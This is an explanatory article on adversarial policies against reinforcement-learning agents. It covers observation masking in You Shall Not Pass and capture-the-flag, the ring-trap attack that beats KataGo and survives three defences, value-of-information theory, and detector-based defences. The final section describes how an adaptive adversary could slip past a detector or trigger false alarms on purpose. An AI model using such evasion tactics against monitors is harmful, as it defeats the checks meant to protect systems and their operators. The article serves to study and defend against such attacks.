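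The runner in You Shall Not Pass could not use this defence against its blocker. Voting works because most messages come from sources the attacker does not control. All 24 numbers for the blocker's position come from one body, so the attacker controls every subset of them.

### Choosing what each defender sees

An opponent's position usually matters in itself, and hiding it does not stop the opponent from acting. But in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, Frost, Amir and Bopardikar (2026) found that a defending team could do better with parts of its map hidden.

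The game takes place on a network of locations joined by paths. Attackers try to reach a flag, and defenders try to get close enough to tag them first. All defenders follow the same fixed rule. In one version, they take the shortest path to the nearest visible attacker and stay still if they see none. In another, they patrol between well-connected locations near the flags.

Before the game starts, a central planner removes locations from each defender's map. The defender cannot see anyone at those locations or go there. Each defender's map must stay connected and include its own starting point, at least one flag and at least one attacker's starting point. The runner's mask, by contrast, left the runner free to move anywhere. Some of the benefit here could come from restricting the defenders' movement rather than their view, and Frost and colleagues did not test the two separately.

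The attackers have the full map and choose from three rules. They can head straight for the nearest flag, head for a flag while keeping away from defenders, or score the locations within five steps and move towards the best one. Both sides choose at the same time and may pick randomly among several options. The planner looks for the mixture of maps that minimises the expected number of captures against the attackers' best reply.

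Trying every combination of maps is impossible, because two defenders on a network of 200 locations could have up to 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, before excluding invalid ones. Frost and colleagues used a method called Double Oracle, which starts with a small game and expands it. At first, the defenders have only the complete map and the attackers have only one rule. The program calculates the best mixture for each side, then looks for a new option for each that would do better against the other side's mixture. For the attackers, it compares the three rules. For the defenders, it trains a neural network to remove one location at a time until the resulting maps let through as few attackers as possible. It adds these options to the game and repeats the process until the expected number of captures stops improving.

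### From one capture to none

The smallest experiment had 12 locations, one attacker, one defender and one flag. With the complete map, the defender chased the attacker and lost the flag against two of the three attacking rules every time, so the expected number of captures was 1.

The first new map, which removed two locations, stopped the attacker that avoids defenders but not the one that heads straight for the flag. A later map did the opposite. The defender could reduce the expected number of captures to 0.5 by choosing between maps at random, because the attacker did not know which map it was facing. The search eventually found two maps that each stopped both attackers, which reduced that number to 0.

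Some of these maps worked by exploiting a flaw in the defender's own rule. The defender stands still when it cannot see the attacker, so hiding the attacker at the right moment made the defender hold a good position instead of giving chase. It could still catch an attacker that came close, because a tag depends only on distance.

The larger result comes from a street map with 200 locations, three flags close together, two attackers and two patrolling defenders. The expected number of captures was 2 with complete maps, where both attackers reached a flag, and 0 with the chosen maps.

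Each of these results comes from a single starting arrangement. Frost and colleagues also tested ten random arrangements of players and flags in each of three settings, with smaller gains. The average numbers of captures were:

| Defenders' rule | Locations | Complete map | Random maps | Chosen maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase the nearest attacker | 100 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Patrol near the flags | 100 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
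| Patrol near the flags | 200 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 0.65 |

Random maps were no better than the complete map on average, so hiding locations helped only when the program chose them carefully. The results also varied a lot between arrangements, and in some the search found no map better than the complete one. The search's result can never be worse than the complete map's, because the complete map is always one of the defenders' options.

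An expected 0 captures is the best possible result against the three attacking rules, but the defenders never faced an attacker trained to beat their maps. During the search on the 200-location map, the defenders repeatedly reduced captures to 0, but captures rose again when the attackers added another rule. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the maps are too closely fitted to the attackers they were chosen against. A newly trained attacker might learn to travel through locations that the defenders can neither see nor enter, so the fall from 2 captures to 0 is weak evidence of what the defenders can guarantee.

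### Stones on a Go board

In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture an opponent's stones by surrounding them. Each stone is both a move and part of what the other player sees. If a mask replaced the opponent's stones with a fixed pattern, the victim could no longer tell which points were free or which of its own stones were about to be captured. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that adversarial policies still work in this game. The adversary could only place stones or pass, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, at a setting stronger than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It otherwise plays so badly that it loses to amateurs,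 who have no chance against KataGo.

Since a mask is not an option, a defence has to change how the program responds to stones it can see. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three such defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them. KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training, which reduced the original adversary's win rate to 0%, but further training raised that adversary's win rate to 92%. The researchers then retrained KataGo in nine rounds against successive adversaries. A new adversary won 81% of its games against the result at a moderate search setting, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train its victim. Finally, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to test whether the original type caused the weakness. All three defended programs still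 lost to versions of the ring trap, which human players can easily learn to avoid.

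## Why an agent that sees less can win more

The runner in You Shall Not Pass won 99% of its matches against the adversary when it could not see its opponent, but only 14% when it could. Extra information would not be expected to hurt, because a player can always ignore it. Gleave and colleagues contrast the runner with an ideal Bayesian agent, for which information never has a negative value. That comparison needs care, because two different results support the idea that information cannot hurt, and only one of them covers an opponent that is trying to win.

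### Free information and the ideal decision-maker

An ideal Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every possibility, revises those probabilities correctly when it observes something, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average benefit weighted by those probabilities. The value of information is the expected utility of observing before acting, minus the expected utility of acting without observing. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that this value is never negative, as long as observing does not itself reduce utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces similar arguments back to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage.

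Let u_ij be the utility of action *j* if hypothesis H_i is true, and let E_k be one of the things the agent might observe. Define

f(j, k) = P(H₁)P(E_k | H₁)u₁j + P(H₂)P(E_k | H₂)u₂j + …

This is the part of action *j*'s expected utility that comes from the cases in which the agent observes E_k. An agent that looks first can choose a different action for each observation. An agent that doesn't look has to use one action for all of them. Therefore

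Σ_k max_j f(j, k) ≥ max_j Σ_k f(j, k)

where the left side belongs to the agent that looks. The two sides are equal only if some single action is best whatever the agent observes.

Suppose a runner has to pass a blocker on the left or the right, and the blocker dives to each side half the time. Before diving, it leans the same way in 80% of cases. The runner gets through if it picks the other side. The values of f are:

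| Runner's choice | Blocker leans left | Blocker leans right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pass on the right | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A runner that looks at its opponent takes the better entry in each column and gets through 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a runner that doesn't look.

The probabilities in this theorem are the agent's own, and they can be wrong. If a new blocker always leans one way and dives the other, the runner that looks at it still expects to get through 80% of the time but never does. A runner that doesn't look gets through half the time. Torsell explains that Hosiasson's 1931 paper contains two arguments about the value of information. One assumes that the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies, and shows that a better-informed bettor gains at least as much as a less-informed one. The other drops this assumption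 and shows only that the better-informed bettor expects to gain at least as much.

Good's theorem therefore doesn't rule out what happened to the runner. Its responses suited the normal blocker, but it met an opponent that behaved differently. Even an ideal Bayesian runner could lose more often when it can see its opponent's position than when it can't, if it had good reason to expect a normal blocker and met the adversary instead.

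### The blind policy is also a sighted policy

A stronger result holds for the guaranteed win rate in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. This rate doesn't depend on what the player expects.

Let W(π, σ) be the runner's win rate when it uses policy π and the blocker uses σ. Take the blind policy with the best guarantee, call it β, and let *g* be the lowest value of W(β, σ) over all blockers σ. A runner that can see is free to use β as well, by disregarding the numbers for the blocker's position. It then moves exactly as the blind runner would, so every blocker gets the same result against it and its guarantee is also *g*. Other sighted policies may do better. Hence

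best guarantee with sight ≥ best guarantee without sight

The blind policy is easy to construct from the runner's network. The masked entries are constants, so their weighted sum in the network's first layer never changes. Setting those weights to zero and adding the sum as a fixed offset gives a network that receives the opponent's real position but behaves exactly like the masked runner. In the toy runner from the first section, this means setting four weights to zero and adding 0.14 to the hip command. OpenAI's training could have produced such a network but did not favour it, because the network would have lost more often to the normal blocker.

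Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams*, warn that being able to ignore information does not by itself determine what happens in equilibrium, even in a zero-sum game, because the opponent may play differently against a better-informed player. The proof above avoids this problem by taking the worst case over all opponents, including those that know the runner can see. If a zero-sum game has an equilibrium, each player's equilibrium payoff equals the best payoff it can guarantee, so the conclusion also holds in equilibrium. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, likewise state that more information cannot lower a player's equilibrium payoff in such games.

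If a runner wins more when the opponent's position is masked, that is evidence that it plays poorly without the mask. The masked runner wins 99% of its matches against the adversary, and a runner that sees the opponent could do at least as well by ignoring its position. The unmasked runner's win rate is 85 percentage points lower.

It is harder to show that the runner also lacked the best possible guarantee. A policy with the best guarantee can still do worse than a specialist against one opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that chooses at random breaks even against someone who always plays rock, while a player that always chooses paper wins every time. The runner's guarantee is at most 14%. For this to be the best available, some blocker, or some random mixture of blockers, would have to hold every runner to 14% or less. That seems unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out. As Gleave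 and colleagues point out, the win rates do establish that the runner and the normal blocker were not in a Nash equilibrium, because at an equilibrium no change of blocker could have reduced the runner's win rate from 52% to 14%.

### Information outside zero-sum games

When the players' interests are not exactly opposed, information can hurt even a player that uses it perfectly. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, give the example of two firms that choose how much of the same product to make. Suppose production is free and the price is 120 minus total output. In one version, the firms choose without seeing each other's decision. In the other, the follower sees the leader's output before choosing its own, and the leader knows this.

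| Follower sees the leader's output? | Leader's output | Follower's output | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Yes | 60 | 30 | 30 | 1,800 | 900 |

The follower loses 700 because it can see the leader's output. It could announce that it will ignore that output and make 40 anyway, but the leader would have no reason to believe it. Once the leader has made 60, the follower would push the price down to 20 by making 40, and would earn only 800.

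The follower is harmed because the leader knows that the follower can see. If the follower peeked in secret, the leader would still make 40 and the follower would lose nothing. For this reason, Neyman (1991) argues in *The Positive Value of Information* that comparing the equilibria of two separate games is misleading. He places both situations inside one larger game and shows that, in this comparison, the better-informed player cannot be worse off.

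The leader could also make 120 units and reduce the follower's profit to zero, whether or not the follower can see, but it doesn't because its own profit would be zero too. The follower's guaranteed profit is therefore the same in both versions, and its actual profit depends on what the leader finds worthwhile. A blocker has no such reason to hold back, because whatever hurts the runner helps the blocker.

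Information can even hurt both sides. In an example by Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, simplified here to two players, each tries to guess a random number between 0 and 1. Each is penalised for its own error and for any distance between the two guesses, and receives a further penalty of 2 if the other player guesses exactly right. Without information, both guess one half and their average penalty is 1/6 each. If both see the number, the only equilibrium without randomisation is for both to guess it exactly, which gives each a penalty of 2. Neither can avoid this penalty by guessing wrongly, because it depends on the other player's guess. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, describe cases in which information benefits only the player that does not receive it.

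Gleave and colleagues limited their attack to zero-sum games partly because even the best policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity such as driving. Drivers are more likely to pull out in front of a car if they know it will brake for them. The car's passengers might arrive sooner if other drivers believed it couldn't see them, but we couldn't infer from this that the car drives badly, although the same inference works for the runner.

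### Four policies in a cycle

The four win rates form a cycle, which Gleave and colleagues show in their slides:

| Winner | Loser | Winner's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Masked runner | Adversary | 99% |
| Adversary | Normal runner | 86% |
| Normal runner | Normal blocker | 52% |
| Normal blocker | Masked runner | 78% |

In a transitive game, we can rank the policies so that each beats every one below it. A cycle makes this ranking impossible, so the policies are non-transitive, like rock, paper and scissors. Gleave and colleagues find this surprising because the games resemble human sports, in which professionals reliably beat amateurs.

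The evidence that the normal runner beats the normal blocker is weak. Its 52% win rate over 1,000 matches could be due to chance if the two are evenly matched, and its win rate in the re-implementation's results table is only 48.9%. If the normal blocker is slightly better, there is no cycle, and the agents rank from best to worst as follows: normal blocker, masked runner, adversary, normal runner.

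But that ranking would be of little use, because it places the masked runner above the normal runner even though the normal runner does much better against the top-ranked blocker. Which runner is better depends on the opponent, with a gap of 30 points in one direction and 85 in the other, so no single measure of skill can explain all four results. This reversal is much too large to be chance, and it matters more than whether the cycle strictly closes.

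Self-play is most reliable when skill is a single quantity, because a policy that learns to beat the latest opponent then also beats all the weaker ones before it. Gleave and colleagues note in their slides that proofs of self-play reaching an equilibrium assume this property, called transitivity. In a non-transitive game such as matching pennies, training can cycle between the same strategies.

Self-play can also fail without going round in circles, and this is probably what happened to the runner. Training never produced anything like the adversary, so the runner had no chance to learn a response and later forget it. Gleave told Filan that self-play probably explores only a small part of the space of possible policies. The runner and the normal blocker may have reached a local equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing its behaviour slightly. This would fit the failed attempts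 to start the attack from normal opponents. Gleave and colleagues expect an attack that starts from random weights to work even on a local equilibrium, because training from there probably wouldn't lead back to the equilibrium.

### Choosing between sight and blindness at random

A rock-paper-scissors player avoids being exploited by choosing at random, and the runner could do the same with its mask. Suppose that before each match it chooses to play with sight with probability *p* and masked otherwise, and that the blocker cannot find out which. Its win rates in percent are

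against the normal blocker: 52p + 22(1 − p) = 22 + 30p

against the adversary: 14p + 99(1 − p) = 99 − 85p

Playing with sight more often raises the first figure and lowers the second, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal. This happens when 115p = 77, or p ≈ 0.67, where both are about 42%. A runner that plays with sight in two matches out of three is therefore guaranteed a win rate of about 42% against either of these two opponents, compared with 14% for the normal runner and 22% for the masked one.

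The same calculation from the blocker's side shows when the mask is worthwhile. If the runner meets the adversary in a fraction *q* of its matches, it wins 52 − 38*q* percent of them without the mask and 22 + 77*q* percent with it. The two rates are equal at *q* ≈ 0.26, so a runner that knows it will meet the adversary in fewer than about a quarter of its matches wins most often by never using the mask. If the true share is 5%, the normal runner wins 50% of its matches, the random mixture 42% and the masked runner 26%. Mixing is useful mainly when the runner doesn't know how often it will be attacked, or when the attacker can choose how often to attack.

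Retraining makes the mask even less attractive. The runner fine-tuned on both opponents wins 43% of matches against one and about 90% against the other, more than the mixture wins against either. Using the normal runner in about 55% of matches and the fine-tuned one in the rest guarantees a win rate of 48% against either opponent. The best mixture of the three runners never uses the masked one.

None of these guarantees extends to other blockers. Against the tripping adversary from the retraining experiments, the normal runner won 24% of its matches and a fine-tuned runner won 12%, so any mixture of those two would win at most 24%. The mixture of the normal and masked runners would still win 42% only if the masked runner won at least 79% of its matches against this adversary, which seems unlikely.

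### The mask as a fallback

The runner could mask its opponent's position only when a detector flags the opponent as an adversary, instead of choosing at random. This runner counts as a sighted policy, since it uses what it sees to decide when to mask. With a perfect detector, it would win 52% of its matches against the normal blocker and 99% against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues list detection as future work and suggest the method they had used to study the victims' networks, which measures how unusual a network's activations are.

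Real detectors make two kinds of error. If this one wrongly triggers the mask in a fraction *f* of matches against the normal blocker, and misses the adversary in a fraction *m* of matches against it, the runner's win rates are

against the normal blocker: 52 − 30f

against the adversary: 99 − 85m

| False alarms (*f*) | Missed adversaries (*m*) | Wins against the normal blocker | Wins against the adversary |
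|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 52% | 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 50.5% | 94.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 49% | 82% |
| 30% | 10% | 43% | 90.5% |
| 33% | 67% | 42% | 42% |

The last row describes a detector that ignores the opponent and raises an alarm in a third of matches, which is equivalent to the random mixture. The detector in the row above gives roughly the same results as fine-tuning the runner. A detector with a false alarm rate below 30% and a miss rate below about 10% would therefore make the mask a better defence than fine-tuning against these two opponents, and it would leave the runner's weights unchanged.

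Missing an adversary lowers the runner's chance of winning a match by nearly three times as much as a false alarm does (85 points against 30), but false alarms may still do more damage overall if attacks are rare. Suppose that one match in 100 is against the adversary and the detector catches 90% of these. The mask then adds 0.01 × 0.9 × 85, or about 0.77 points, to the runner's overall win rate. If the detector raises a false alarm in a fraction *f* of the other matches, this subtracts 0.99 × 30*f* points. The runner gains overall only if *f* is below about 2.6%.

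A detector based on unusual activations might meet that standard in some games but not others. In Sumo Humans, it could raise many false alarms, because unfamiliar normal wrestlers produced activations at least as unusual as those produced by a random opponent. In You Shall Not Pass, it might also flag a blocker that flails at random, but that would do no harm, because the masked runner beats that blocker nearly every time.

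The formulas also assume that the runner decides before the match whether to mask. In practice, the detector has to watch the opponent first, while the runner sees the same movements. If the activations become clearly unusual only as the runner begins to topple, the mask comes too late. A correct but delayed alarm would then be worth less than the full 85 points.

An adaptive adversary, trained against the runner with its detector in place, could lower every figure in the table. It could find movements that confuse the runner without setting off the alarm, which would raise *m*, or learn to trip the masked runner, which would lower the 99%. A competent blocker could also contort itself briefly to set off the alarm on purpose, then get up and block a runner that can no longer see it. The blocker would then control the false-alarm rate, and at f = 1 the runner is back to winning 22% of its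 matches.
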